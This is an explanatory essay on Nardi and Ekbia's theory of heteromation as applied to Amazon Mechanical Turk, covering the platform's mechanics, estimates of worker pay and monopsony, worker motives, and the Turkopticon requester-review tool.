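# Bonnie Nardi on Mechanical Turk and microwork as heteromated cognitive labor

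## How Mechanical Turk worked and why Nardi and Ekbia call it heteromation

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace where businesses and researchers paid people, usually a few cents at a time, for small tasks that software did badly or could not do. It opened in 2005 and closed in September 2026. Microwork is the general term for paid online work split into very small tasks and offered to a large pool of people.

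Heteromation is a word coined by Bonnie Nardi, an anthropologist of computing at the University of California, Irvine, and Hamid Ekbia, an informatics scholar at Indiana University who had written a critical study of artificial intelligence (AI). It describes computer systems that depend on free or cheap human labor whose economic value goes to someone other than the laborer, and they count Mechanical Turk as one. They contrast it with automation, in which technology is meant to run with almost no human intervention. Nardi had earlier written an ethnography of the video game World of Warcraft, and the theory has covered game players as well as Mechanical Turk's workers since its early papers.

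### One task, from posting to payment

A retailer that wanted to know whether two photographs showed the same shoe could post the question on Mechanical Turk as a "Human Intelligence Task", or HIT. The retailer, called a "requester", wrote the instructions, set a price of at least one cent, and chose a time limit and the number of workers who should answer. A requester with a handful of photographs could do this on a web page, while one with a hundred thousand would use the programming interface, which let its own software post HITs, collect the answers, and approve or reject them.

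Workers chose HITs from a list and worked whatever hours they liked. Requesters could screen workers by country, by a qualifying test or by the share of their past tasks that other requesters had accepted, and workers who did not meet the criteria never saw the HIT. In *From Crowd Labor to Cloud Labor*, Lilly Irani describes how some requesters checked answers by giving several workers the same question and treating the majority answer as correct, while others included questions whose answers they already knew. Irani had observed this closely as one of the builders of Turkopticon, a site where workers review requesters.

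Then the requester accepted or rejected the work. Large requesters used software to decide whom to pay. Acceptance released the payment, and Amazon charged the requester a commission, which was at least 20 percent by 2019. A rejected worker got no pay and a lower acceptance rate, which could shut them out of later tasks. Either way, the requester kept the work and the intellectual property in it. A worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester through a web form, but most requesters did not answer personally and Amazon did not require them to. Dahn Tamir, who posted tasks on a large scale, told Irani that the time spent reading such an email "costs more than what you paid them".

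Amazon's terms made every worker an independent contractor. United States law exempts contractors from minimum wage and other labor protections on the assumption that they run their own businesses, with room for profit, judgment and risk. Employers there have long tried, with mixed success, to classify home workers and pieceworkers as contractors because it lowers their costs. Mechanical Turk workers supplied their own computer and internet connection and earned a piece rate for each accepted task. Workers in the United States and India could draw their earnings in dollars or rupees, while those in about a hundred other countries received Amazon credit.

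### "Artificial artificial intelligence"

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk for its own use. Its website had many duplicate product pages, and its engineers judged the problem "insurmountable" for AI, a word that Irani traces to the company's patent. Hiring and managing a large temporary staff would have been slow and expensive, so the engineers built a website where many people could compare product pages at once, from their own computers, and be paid per product. When Amazon offered the same service to outsiders, its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, introduced it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as "human-as-a-service", a play on "software-as-a-service", the term for software that customers rent over the internet.

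Amazon also called the service "artificial artificial intelligence", because a program sends out a question as if to an AI system and a person answers it. The name Mechanical Turk is the same joke. The original Mechanical Turk was an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human chess master hidden in the cabinet. Amazon, then, was quite open with its customers that people did the work, and it sold them the convenience of not having to deal with those people one by one.

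### What the word means

Nardi and Ekbia set out the idea in 2014 in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, an article for the journal *First Monday*. According to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research body, the article describes a shift from automation, which aimed to disallow human intervention at nearly every point, to systems that "push critical tasks to end users as indispensable mediators". Its cases were Mechanical Turk, social media and two video games, Foldit and League of Legends. Foldit players help predict protein structures. In League of Legends, players used a feature called the Tribunal to judge other players' misconduct, and an algorithm set the punishment.

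A mediator, in this sense, is someone the system needs in order to do its job. The clearest examples are robots such as PARO, a furry robot seal for people with dementia, which Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović (2015) discuss in *On the Margins of the Machine*. Its inventor describes it as acting autonomously, but observers in a nursing home found that residents often ignored it until staff or family drew them in. Ekbia and colleagues distinguish heteromated systems, which always need a person, from "mixed autonomy", where a robot handles some tasks alone and asks a person for help with others.

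This definition describes how a system functions but leaves open who profits. *Inequality and Limits*, a single-author conference paper Nardi published in 2015, adds profit to the definition. It describes heteromation as a labor relation in which humans and machines collaborate, the human has a marginal role "computationally or organizationally", and the economic benefit goes to someone other than the laborer. Nardi calls this last condition crucial. Nardi and Ekbia's 2017 book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, gives the machine less prominence. Platform.coop's summary of the book defines heteromation as the "extraction of economic value" from people who work for little or no money over computer networks, and the book presents this as a new logic of capital accumulation.

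Mechanical Turk workers were both "indispensable", as they were described in 2014, and "marginal", as they were described in 2015. Requesters needed human answers, so they could not do without workers as a group. But if any one worker refused a price, complained or left, someone else took the HIT and the work went on. Irani calls workers in this position "fungible cognition".

### The argument, step by step

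Put together from these writings, the case runs as follows.

1. Automation drives people out of jobs.
2. The new systems fall short of their promise, typically where a task needs human judgment.
3. Computer networks reach large numbers of people who will supply that judgment for little or nothing.
4. The owners of the systems keep the economic gain, and because the people are not employees, the owners owe them none of what an employer would.

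The 2014 article connects the first and third steps with a stronger claim, that heteromation draws back in the people whom automation drove out. In Ekbia and colleagues' version, which starts from the technology, an innovation promises to reduce human burden but falls short because of technical limits. People then come in as "users, customers, participants, or cheap laborers" to make up the difference, and their contribution goes unacknowledged and unrewarded.

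Amazon's duplicate pages fit the middle of this argument almost perfectly, because software could not do the job and the web supplied people who could. The first step fits less well. In Irani's account, Amazon was avoiding the expense of temporary staff, and nothing suggests that the people who compared product pages had lost earlier jobs to machines. Some may have, but showing this would require evidence about their work histories. The robotics paper's term "unrewarded" does not fit either, since workers on Mechanical Turk earned money. Ekbia had acknowledged this elsewhere. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (Ekbia, Mattioli, Kouper and colleagues, 2015) compares the platform with other projects that split large jobs among many people and adds that it "involves some financial compensation".

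The fourth step is the strongest for Mechanical Turk. In *Automation and Heteromation*, a 2017 blog post about their book, Nardi and Ekbia write that capitalism has found its way to cheap labor with "absolutely no obligations to laborers as human beings with basic needs". The contractor clause in Amazon's terms removed nearly all such obligations. Ekbia and colleagues point out that companies using heteromated systems also spend less on managing, scheduling, training and disciplining people, because algorithms and other users do it for them. Irani's requesters, for example, stopped showing their tasks to weak workers rather than training them.

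### The debt to Marx

The word "extraction" draws on Karl Marx's idea of surplus value. In Marx's account, a wage covers roughly what workers need to live on, workers produce more than that in a day, and the owner of the business keeps the difference. Ekbia and colleagues say that their use of "labor" is roughly based on this theory, and they describe it as value going to corporate owners "at the expense of subsistence living for the laborer". Ekbia and Nardi (2015), in *The Political Economy of Computing*, add the related idea of class, in which one group owns the means of production and can therefore hire those who do not. They count the owners of Amazon, Facebook and Google as today's equivalent of the Carnegies and Rockefellers.

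Mechanical Turk does not fit the theory perfectly. The workers owned their own equipment but could reach buyers only through Amazon's marketplace. Amazon and the requester also both gained from the work, Amazon through its commission and the requester through the finished data, and the theory does not divide the gain between them.

Measuring surplus value is a bigger difficulty, and Nardi concedes that "we do not have ways to calculate the value of the uncompensated labor". For microwork, at least the price of a HIT is known, but the answer's value to the requester usually is not. When Ekbia and Nardi (2018) write in *From Form to Content* that heteromation "seems to verify" Marx's labor theory of value, they claim more than their cases show, because an economist who rejects Marx would also expect companies to profit from cheap labor. A reader can accept the descriptive part of the argument,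 about who needs whom and who owes what, without accepting the theory of value.

### Five kinds of labor, and where microwork went

The 2017 book sorts heteromated labor into five kinds. Communicative labor is posting content on social media. Cognitive labor includes microwork and self-service. Creative labor ranges from gaming to literary writing. Organizing labor is the work of collaborative groups such as citizen scientists, volunteers who collect or process research data. Emotional labor is often hidden inside paid jobs. For example, Brazilian shopkeepers help customers with banking kiosks in their shops but get no share of the value the bank gains from their help.

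Two years earlier Nardi had arranged the same territory differently.

| Activity | *Inequality and Limits*, 2015 | The book, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Low-cost casual labor, with Uber | Cognitive |
| Self-service (bank machines, fast-food kiosks) | A heading of its own | Cognitive |
| Modifying video games | Cognitive, unpaid | Creative |
| Posting on social media | Communicative, unpaid | Communicative |
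| Supporting social robots | Emotional, unpaid | Emotional |

The 2015 classification first divided heteromated labor by whether it was paid. Mechanical Turk and Uber were on the paid side, as badly paid short-term contract work. "Cognitive" labor was a subdivision of the unpaid side, for people who wrote game modifications or political essays for nothing. The book instead sorts labor by the human capacity it uses. Nardi and Ekbia remark that their five kinds closely resemble a list of abilities that the McKinsey Global Institute, a business research group, drew up to estimate which occupations machines could take over.

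The reason for the newer scheme is that it matches the question of what machines still lack. Comparing two product pages does call on the same faculties as finding the right button on a self-checkout. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of self-checkout in shops, applies the concept this way, describing machines that shift work to unpaid customers and still need employees to watch over them. But putting both kinds of work under one heading makes it harder to see that a worker whose HITs are rejected loses the day's income, while a shopper at a self-checkout loses a few minutes.

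### Workers who know they are working

The same problem affects the concept of heteromation as a whole. Ekbia and colleagues write that the rewards heteromated systems offer often keep people from noticing "that work is even being done". For example, a player who answers a beginner's questions thinks of it as part of the game. But Mechanical Turk workers knew they were working. They chose a task with a listed price, did it, and waited to see whether they would be paid.

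Ekbia and Nardi did not say otherwise. Their examples of hidden work in that passage are video games and social media, and when Nardi writes that participants are "usually unaware" of the value they produce, she is referring to unpaid labor. Ekbia and Nardi's phrase "invisible and/or meagerly rewarded contribution of humans" is worded to cover both groups. Some heteromated labor is invisible to the people who do it and some is merely poorly paid, so the "and/or" keeps the statement true, but it leaves only one common feature, that somebody else profits, which on Marx's account is true of all wage labor.

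In 2018, Ekbia and Nardi distinguished heteromated labor from ordinary employment. They counted Uber drivers as heteromated, but not workers in fast food, coffee bars, construction, nursing homes and Walmart, though those jobs are also ill-paid and insecure. They did not state a rule, but the Uber example suggests that work is heteromated when an algorithm connects the worker to the customer and the company takes on none of an employer's duties. Mechanical Turk clearly meets both conditions. Nursing homes are harder to classify, because the staff who coax residents toward the robot PARO were a leading example of heteromated labor in 2015. The two statements are consistent if the term applies to tasks rather than jobs, so that an aide is heteromated while working with the robot and an ordinary employee for the rest of the shift. Even then, the aide's situation is very different from that of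 someone who relied on HITs to pay the rent.

Irani (2021), in *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, a review of the book, best explains what the broad category of heteromation adds. Scholars had studied these activities separately and used different terms for them: "playbor" for gaming, "prosumer" for consumers who also produce, and "ghost work" for the people behind machine learning. Nardi and Ekbia asked how companies get people to take part in each activity and who keeps the proceeds, which let them include cases that the specialists had overlooked, above all the Brazilian kiosks. Studying the activities together also shows how one group affects another. Ekbia and Nardi observe that when some people give content away, others can charge less for theirs, so unpaid contributors and badly paid professionals belong in one analysis even if they never meet.

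The losses are clearest in the discussion of remedies. Nardi and Ekbia end their post with a list of questions. The list begins with Mechanical Turk workers who need their tiny earnings for basic living expenses, and a few lines later it turns to Yelp, the review site, which makes users change a setting every time they want reviews in a different order. Nardi and Ekbia acknowledge that the list ranges from "life and death matters" to "petty corporate diktats". Still, the two complaints have little in common. A worker wants higher pay per HIT and some recourse against unfair rejection. Neither matters to people who post reviews for free, who want to know what the company does with their reviews and perhaps to have some say over it.

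Another gap, according to Irani, is that the book does not engage with research on race and gender, which leaves out part of the explanation for Mechanical Turk. Early computing divided scientists, who got the credit, from human "computers", who did the calculations and whose work was seen as mere translation. Irani sees the platform as a revival of that division, in which tasks seen as menial or machine-like fall to people of lower standing. A theory that begins from what machines cannot yet do does not readily explain why certain people end up doing that work, or why it pays them so little.

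Later writers have tended to use "heteromation" more narrowly. In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, Nemer and Sobral (2025) apply it to the crowdworkers, data annotators and content moderators behind AI systems, nearly all of whom do low-paid work that the public does not see. They leave out Nardi and Ekbia's game players and grocery shoppers but keep the parts of the idea that best describe Mechanical Turk, which are the dependence of supposedly autonomous systems on people and the poor terms on which those people work.

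## Whether the pay is exploitative when people choose the work

In 2017 Nardi and Ekbia wrote that Mechanical Turk workers earned about $2.00 an hour and that many of them needed the money for basic living expenses. They were responding to economists who regard such earnings as "extra" income.

People who defend the pay point out that the work was voluntary. Workers chose their tasks and hours, and they could abandon a task halfway through. If they kept coming back, they presumably preferred the work to their alternatives, and forcing requesters to pay more might have left some of them without it. In *Being A Turker*, Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues quote the Forbes blogger Tim Worstall, who held that half a million people had found work at pay rates "they're entirely happy with".

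Nardi accepts much of this argument. Her 2015 paper lists the advantages of paid work at home for parents, caregivers, and disabled or chronically ill people, and she sees "nothing inherently wrong with digitally mediated labor". She objects to the rate of pay and to who keeps the gain. Workers' consent is weaker evidence that either is fair than it seems, because they agreed to a price per task and could rarely tell beforehand what hourly wage it came to.

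### What a piece rate leaves out

The wage depends on four things:

hourly wage = pay × (1 − rejection rate) ÷ (task time + unpaid time)

Pay is the price of one HIT, and both times are in hours. For example, if a hypothetical HIT pays 10 cents and takes 60 seconds, a worker can complete sixty in an hour and earn $6.00. If the worker needs another 30 seconds to find each one, they complete only forty an hour and earn $4.00. If requesters then reject 5 percent of the answers, the hourly wage drops to $3.80.

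An employer who pays by the hour also pays for the time workers spend searching for tasks, and so has a reason to reduce it. On Mechanical Turk, workers were not paid for that time, or for time lost to confusing instructions and web forms that failed before an answer went through. The requester, who wrote the instructions, and Amazon, which built the search page, lost little when workers' time was wasted.

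### Where the two dollars came from

Nardi and Ekbia cite no source for the $2.00 in their post, but similar estimates were already circulating. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies that relied on workers' own reports and arrived at $1 to $6 an hour, and the press had reported an average of about $2. The 2017 paper is the best-known measurement, but it cannot be the source of the figure because it did not appear until December 2017.

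One article with that average is The Nation's *How Crowdworkers Became the Ghosts in the Digital Machine*, which P2P Foundation's *Mechanical Turk* quotes at length. It describes a worker named Costello, who in February 2013 spent about sixty hours a week finding and doing HITs and made about $150 a week, or $2.50 an hour. February was a good month, and in March Costello made only about $50 a week. Costello turned down work at $1.20 an hour as "more undignified than begging" but wavered at $2. Nardi and Ekbia may have had another source, but the number they used was a familiar rough estimate based largely on what workers remembered.

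### What the logs and surveys found

Hara and colleagues used records rather than workers' memories. The records came from a browser plug-in that workers had installed to see the hourly value of their tasks. It logged when each worker accepted a HIT and when the worker submitted it or "returned" it (handed it back unfinished and unpaid). The data cover 2,676 workers and 3.8 million HITs between September 2014 and January 2017.

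The median worker earned $1.77 an hour when Hara and colleagues added up the time between accepting and finishing each HIT. Workers often accepted several HITs at once to reserve them, so this method counted the overlapping minutes twice. Correcting for that raised the median to $2.11, and including short gaps between tasks lowered it to $1.99. The $2.00 estimate was therefore close to the median. The mean was higher, at $3.13 by the first method, and about 4 percent of workers averaged more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

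Workers on forums often complain about rejection, but rejected HITs took up less than 1 percent of working time in the records that showed an outcome. Returned HITs took up nearly a third of all logged time, about 46,000 of 144,000 hours. Some workers may have returned HITs they expected to be rejected in order to protect their approval ratings, but the log does not record their reasons.

The total of 46,000 hours should be treated with some caution because a small number of very long HITs make up much of it. The median returned HIT lasted 28 seconds, while the average lasted more than six minutes. Nobody can tell from the log whether a worker spent an hour struggling with a broken form or left the page open during lunch. But the low wage does not depend on these hours. When Hara and colleagues excluded every HIT that paid nothing, the median HIT still paid only $3.31 an hour.

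They also found that the average requester paid $11.58 an hour. This average is high because it counts each requester once, however little work the requester offered. Thousands of requesters posted a single HIT, while one posted more than 400,000, and a fairly small group of bulk requesters supplied most of the badly paid work. Transcribing, tagging and similar tasks paid a median of $1.26 an hour, compared with $8.94 for rating and categorizing. Workers could therefore earn decent pay on the platform if they could find the better-paid tasks.

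Surveys give higher figures. Pew Research Center's 2016 report *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* surveyed 2,884 workers in the United States about their pay and hours through Mechanical Turk. About 52 percent reported earning less than $5 an hour, and only 8 percent reported $8 or more. Amazon showed workers their earnings but not their hours, so these hourly wages are the workers' own estimates. The sample was also not random.

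*Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports on surveys of 3,500 people in 75 countries by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Six Silberman, who had built Turkopticon with Irani, co-wrote the report. According to Gizmodo, workers across five microtask platforms averaged $4.43 for an hour of paid work and $3.31 once the ILO counted unpaid time. An article on VoxEU puts the unpaid time at about 20 minutes an hour. This is consistent with the pay figures, since adding 20 unpaid minutes to each paid hour would reduce $4.43 to $3.32.

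Pay differed greatly by location, averaging $4.70 an hour for workers in North America and $1.33 for those in Africa. The Consumer Federation of California's *The perils of microtask work* gives the ILO's median for Mechanical Turk workers in the United States as $5.63 an hour, including unpaid time.

| Source | Whom it covers | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers with the plug-in, 2014–2017 | Median $1.77 to $2.11 |
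| Pew Research Center | US Mechanical Turk workers, 2016 | Under $5 for 52 percent |
| Berg and colleagues | US Mechanical Turk workers | Median $5.63 |
| Berg and colleagues | Five platforms, 75 countries | Mean $3.31 |

Part of the gap between $2 and $5.63 probably comes from memory, because people forget the time they spent on tasks they gave up. Another part comes from counting every worker equally. The median person in the plug-in data logged about six hours in all, but counts as much toward the median wage as someone who worked full time. Hara and colleagues note that wages are higher when calculated per task than per worker, because a few people did many of the well-paid HITs. The $2 estimate therefore describes the typical account fairly well but is probably too low for a committed American worker. By all of these measures, though, most workers earned less than the US minimum wage.

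### Newer figures from other platforms

Recent numbers are harder to compare because they come from other platforms and often cover better-paid work on AI training data. A survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available, and 26 percent spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would make about $11.75 an hour overall.

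Pay varies even more across countries. A researcher at the Australian research centre ADM+S who interviewed data workers found that most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, for as little as A$6 a day. Workers in rich countries earned A$400 to A$800 an hour for rare specialist tasks.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports the hourly pay workers said they would accept for a study that runs over several sessions. The average was about $13 on Mechanical Turk, $10.50 on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and $8.50 on the microtask site Toloka. Although these figures are wishes rather than earnings, they fit badly with the idea that workers are happy with whatever the market offers. Prolific makes requesters estimate how long a task will take and base a minimum payment on that time. A platform can evidently keep the piece rate and still set a minimum, although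 this minimum does not cover the time spent looking for tasks.

### How much requesters could underpay

Low pay does not prove that anyone is taking advantage of the workers, because the work might be worth very little. To find out, one has to compare the pay with the value of the work. Nardi and Ekbia appealed to Marx but gave no numbers for this comparison. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) attempted it using ordinary labor economics in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*.

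Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay less without losing many workers. Economists measure it by the elasticity of labor supply, ε, the percentage change in the number of people willing to take a job when its pay rises by 1 percent. In a perfectly competitive market ε is enormous, since a requester who paid slightly below the going rate would lose everyone. If ε is 0.1, a requester who cuts pay by 10 percent loses only about 1 percent of the workers.

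Dube and colleagues estimated ε in two ways. The first used records of about 645,000 batches of HITs from 2014 to 2017 and treated how fast a batch filled as a sign of how willing workers were to accept it. In the raw data, better-paid batches took longer to fill, presumably because they differed in other ways, such as being harder. So they trained machine-learning models to predict each batch's pay and filling time from its wording, size, time limit and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted, but an extra 1 percent of pay shortened the time by only about 0.08 percent.

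The second method used five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random. In one of them, 1,800 workers who had agreed to hear about future tasks were offered the same task, labeling a product review as positive or negative, for 3, 4 or 5 cents. None could see what the others were offered. Of the 600 workers offered each price, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. Raising the pay by two-thirds brought in 14 more people out of 600, a difference small enough to be chance. Pooling the three experiments of this type gave an ε of 0.06, which is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the weighted average over all five was 0.14. In the version published in 2020, Dube and colleagues summarize the estimates as "around 0.1".

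To get from ε to a wage, suppose each finished task is worth v to the requester, who pays w and attracts N workers. The requester's gain is (v − w) × N. Raising w brings in more workers, but it also means paying more to everyone who would have come anyway. The gain is largest where these two effects balance, and that happens at

wage = value produced × ε ÷ (1 + ε)

With ε at 0.1, the worker receives about 9 percent of the value produced, and with ε at 0.14, about 12 percent. If ε were 9, the share would be 90 percent. Dube and colleagues use a fuller version of this calculation, which separates attracting workers to a batch from keeping them there, and conclude that workers received less than 20 percent of the value they produced. An earlier study of nurses, whose results are among the lowest in the research on monopsony, implies a similar share.

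The elasticity is well supported, since quite different methods agree on it, but the 20 percent is an inference. Nobody observed what a labeled review was worth to the person who ordered it, and Dube and colleagues state that the formula assumes requesters push pay down as far as is profitable. Some requesters were probably more generous than that, given how many paid above the minimum wage.

A defender of the market might also point out that inelastic supply means many workers would have done the task for even less, so they gained from the deal. They did gain compared with having no Mechanical Turk, which is the comparison Worstall makes. Nardi and Ekbia compare the wage with what someone else gained from the work. Workers' consent is evidence only that the trade left them better off, and the other side may still get most of the benefit.

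The monopsony study supports the claim of extraction without Marx's theory of value, provided that "extraction" means paying people well below the value of their work because they are in a weak position to hold out for more. It does not support Marx's further claim that owners keep a surplus even when they compete hard for workers, since the gap between pay and value that Dube and colleagues describe would shrink with competition. They trace the gap to workers' varied tastes, the absence of bargaining, and the difficulty of comparing tasks, because nobody could sort the list of HITs by real hourly wage. A better search page would have made tasks easier to compare, but Dube and colleagues suggest that Amazon had enough market power of its own to do without one.

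They also address how Amazon and the requesters divided the gain, a question the theory of heteromation leaves open. They estimate that much of it went to the requesters, and add that this may have suited Amazon if requesters responded more readily than workers to better terms.

### Why people did the work

Low pay might matter less if workers enjoyed the tasks. *Not Just in it for the Money*, Nardi's 2015 qualitative study with Jiang and Wagner, examined the benefits that workers saw in microwork. Nardi cites it to show that even people who do Mechanical Turk's repetitive tasks report motives beyond money.

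Martin and colleagues concluded more firmly that workers were motivated by money. One of them spent seven months and more than 200 hours reading Turker Nation, a forum where workers talked to each other. When the forum discussed whether people did HITs for fun, a typical reply was "I do it for the cash". Enjoyment was a side benefit, and workers mostly mentioned it when a HIT also paid well. Martin and colleagues criticize researchers who got the same answer in surveys but discounted it because they thought nobody could be working for so little.

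The forum posts show that some workers needed the money much more than others. Workers reported earning between about $50 and $15,000 in a year. One whose employer had cut wages would "much rather have my salary back and drop turking". Another had rent due that day and was trying to keep the electricity and internet on, which they needed to earn anything. But a third was content with $8 an hour "sitting in my sweats at home", and workers valued having no commute and no fixed hours.

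These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. People who work "not just" for the money still work partly for the money, and a forum for finding better-paid HITs naturally attracts people who take the pay seriously. Workers' enjoyment is also weak evidence against Nardi's argument, since she wants to change the terms of heteromated work rather than the tasks themselves, with a basic income among other things.

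### Casual and professional workers

Silberman's dissertation, *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work* (2015), which Nardi co-supervised, separates casual workers from "professionals", who rely on the income to meet basic needs. The professionals were a fairly small fraction of the workers but did most of the work. According to Silberman, most of them lived in the United States and were educated and skilled, and many said they did the work because they could not get other jobs. This contradicts the usual defenses of low pay, such as the claims that people who depend on the income live in places with a low cost of living, and that anyone dissatisfied can easily find something else.

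With this distinction, both sides can be right about different people. In Pew's survey, 53 percent of workers said that Mechanical Turk supplied "very little" of their income, as the economists argue, while the 25 percent who said it supplied all or most of their income fit Nardi and Ekbia's account. This second group was poorer, with 61 percent in households making less than $40,000 a year, but it earned hardly more per hour. Nardi and Ekbia's point is stronger when tasks are counted instead of people. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that the most active fifth of workers did 80 percent of the HITs. Not all of these workers depended on the money, but a requester's batch was much more likely to go to someone who worked long hours than the headcount would suggest.

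The charge of exploitation is strongest for professionals with no other job. A casual worker with a salary was free to leave, and $2 for an idle hour in front of the television may have been fair. But both groups worked at the same prices. A requester could screen workers by location or approval rate but could not offer more to those who needed the money, and had little reason to as long as enough people would take the HIT for pennies. One worker on Turker Nation complained that the idea of doing HITs for fun "helps create low pay" for everybody else.

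## What keeps workers invisible and what Turkopticon changed

Requesters could set a low price without learning who accepted it. Irani (2015) writes in *The cultural work of microwork* that each answer came with the time the worker had taken and the worker's ID, a long string of letters and numbers. The answers arrived in a spreadsheet or went directly into the requester's program, as they would from an ordinary computing service.

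### An ID in place of a name

Sharon Chiarella, who ran Mechanical Turk at Amazon, defended anonymity as a protection for workers. At an industry meetup in 2009, Leila Chirayath Janah, who later founded the outsourcing company SamaSource, asked why workers had no profiles like those of borrowers on the lending site Kiva. Chiarella answered that requesters might use profiles to discriminate, since many workers lived in India and elsewhere outside the United States. Silberman, who also spoke there, was unconvinced because requesters already screened out foreign workers by their internet addresses. At another meetup, Irani heard young engineers joke that they would block anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket.

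Requesters could also keep their own records on each worker ID. One had workers play a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind and found that the results predicted accuracy slightly better than Amazon's acceptance rate. Amazon's site, however, gave workers no way to rate requesters or filter out bad ones. An employee of a startup close to Amazon's engineers told Irani that Amazon had little reason to fix this, because workers were plentiful while requesters needed persuading to try a new kind of workforce.

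The imbalance mattered most when a requester rejected work. The rejection form had a box for the reason, which could not be left blank but accepted any text. Silberman reports that some requesters typed "1", "X" or a period. Amazon's agreement required requesters to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction" but did not define the phrase, and under another clause Amazon would not help resolve disputes. Workers who complained to Amazon typically got a form reply to the same effect.

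Because large requesters let software decide whom to pay, often no person had looked at the rejected work. If two workers labeled a photograph differently, for example, the software might bring in a third and pay only the two who agreed, so a worker who noticed something the others had missed would go unpaid. In *Turkopticon*, their 2013 paper about the review site they built, Irani and Silberman quote the head of a crowdsourcing company on what happened to complaints. If enough workers objected to a task, the company might revise its algorithm, but it rarely reversed past decisions.

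Hiding the workers also pleased investors. At an industry panel that Irani describes, the head of a microwork startup wondered whether it was a labor or a software business. An investor replied that software companies sold at higher valuations and added, "I was hoping it was a technology company and not a labor company." Irani concludes that microwork companies had a financial reason to emphasize their automatic management rather than the people it managed. This supports Nardi and Ekbia's view that hidden labor enriches the owners of a system, although here owners gained from the share price as well as cheap work.

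### Workers who knew each other

Amazon's design treated workers as separate and interchangeable, but many worked together. Gray, Suri, Ali and Kulkarni (2016), in *The Crowd Is a Collaborative Network*, used fieldwork, interviews, surveys and platform data to show that workers helped one another handle administrative work, find good tasks and trustworthy requesters, and get some of the company an office provides. They did this outside the platform, which provided no space for it.

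Silberman reports that two of the forums ran daily threads about available HITs, and that some of these threads passed a thousand posts in 24 hours. Another thread supported workers with anxiety and depression. Workers also wrote most of the specialized software they relied on, such as HIT Scraper, which searched Amazon's list, left out requesters the worker wanted to avoid, and formatted the results for posting on a forum. Requesters benefited too, because workers told them about broken forms and confusing instructions. The workers were therefore invisible mostly to requesters and the public.

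### A class project that workers started using

In the fall of 2008, Irani and Silberman were taking a course at the University of California, Irvine, with the artist Beatriz da Costa. Turkopticon began when Irani posted a HIT asking workers what they would put in a "Bill of Rights" for themselves. Sixty-seven workers agreed to let the two students publish their answers.

Thirty-five workers said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. Twenty-six wanted faster payment, since requesters could take up to 30 days to decide. Fourteen asked for fair pay in general, and only seven mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum price per HIT. Eight complained that requesters and Amazon did not respond to their concerns.

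Rejection was much more prominent in these answers than in the later time records, where rejected HITs took up less than 1 percent of working time. The question about rights probably encouraged people to describe injustices. But a rejection also lowered the worker's acceptance rate, on top of the lost pay, and some workers cared about the principle. One wrote, "I don't care about the penny I didn't earn," and was angry that Amazon took requesters' money without overseeing what they did.

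Other workers wanted no changes. "We're independent contractors. It happens," one wrote. Several workers asked for a union, and several others said they disliked unions. Irani and Silberman therefore looked for something workers could use whatever they thought about the larger questions.

Irani and Silberman had planned to draw a mock-up of Turkopticon, but da Costa urged them to make a working system, and they wrote it in 48 hours. Sources date Turkopticon to either 2008 or 2009. According to Silberman's dissertation, they built a prototype in October 2008 and launched it in January 2009. The name plays on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Irani and Silberman hoped requesters would behave better if they knew workers might be watching.

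Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company and requester, helped Turkopticon get its first reviews by paying for a HIT that collected 223 of them. Lukas Biewald, one of the company's founders, thought workers should have more information about requesters and considered his company one of the better ones. By 2015 the company, renamed CrowdFlower, had more low ratings on Turkopticon than any other requester.

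### How the reviews worked

The add-on placed a small button beside each requester's name in Amazon's list of HITs. A worker who moved the mouse over it saw the requester's average scores, from 1 to 5, for four qualities:

- communicativity, or how well the requester responded to workers' concerns
- generosity, or how well the HITs paid for the time they took
- fairness in approving and rejecting work
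- promptness in approving work and paying for it

Irani and Silberman kept the scores separate because workers disagreed about which ones mattered. They also required a written comment, which helped readers judge whether to believe the reviewer. To prevent requesters from retaliating, they partly hid reviewers' email addresses.

For the first two years, nobody moderated the reviews. Irani and Silberman then invited the most prolific reviewers to become moderators and posted their names on a worker forum for a week, and no one objected. Any user could flag a review, but it disappeared only if a moderator also flagged it. Irani and Silberman decided not to let all users vote because requesters could have opened accounts, or paid workers, to vote down negative reviews.

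| Date | Registered users | Reviews | Requesters reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 122 | 769 | 407 |
| January 2015 | 43,500 | 201,000 | 34,000 |
| 2016 | 55,000 | 287,000 | 42,000 |

The first two rows come from Silberman's dissertation and the third from Irani and Silberman (2016), in *Stories We Tell About Labor*. Amazon reported 500,000 worker accounts in 2011, so most people who signed up for Mechanical Turk never joined Turkopticon. Only about a third of its members had posted a review by 2015. But Silberman judged from forum discussions that most workers who depended on the income considered Turkopticon essential, and these workers did most of the tasks.

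### What a bad review could do

Workers had always thought that requesters should pay fairly, but requesters who did not faced few consequences. Silberman explains the change using the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between norms and rules, in which only rules carry a penalty. Once workers could warn each other, a requester who treated them badly would find it harder to get good work done quickly. That penalty turned the norm of fair pay into a rule, though only workers enforced it.

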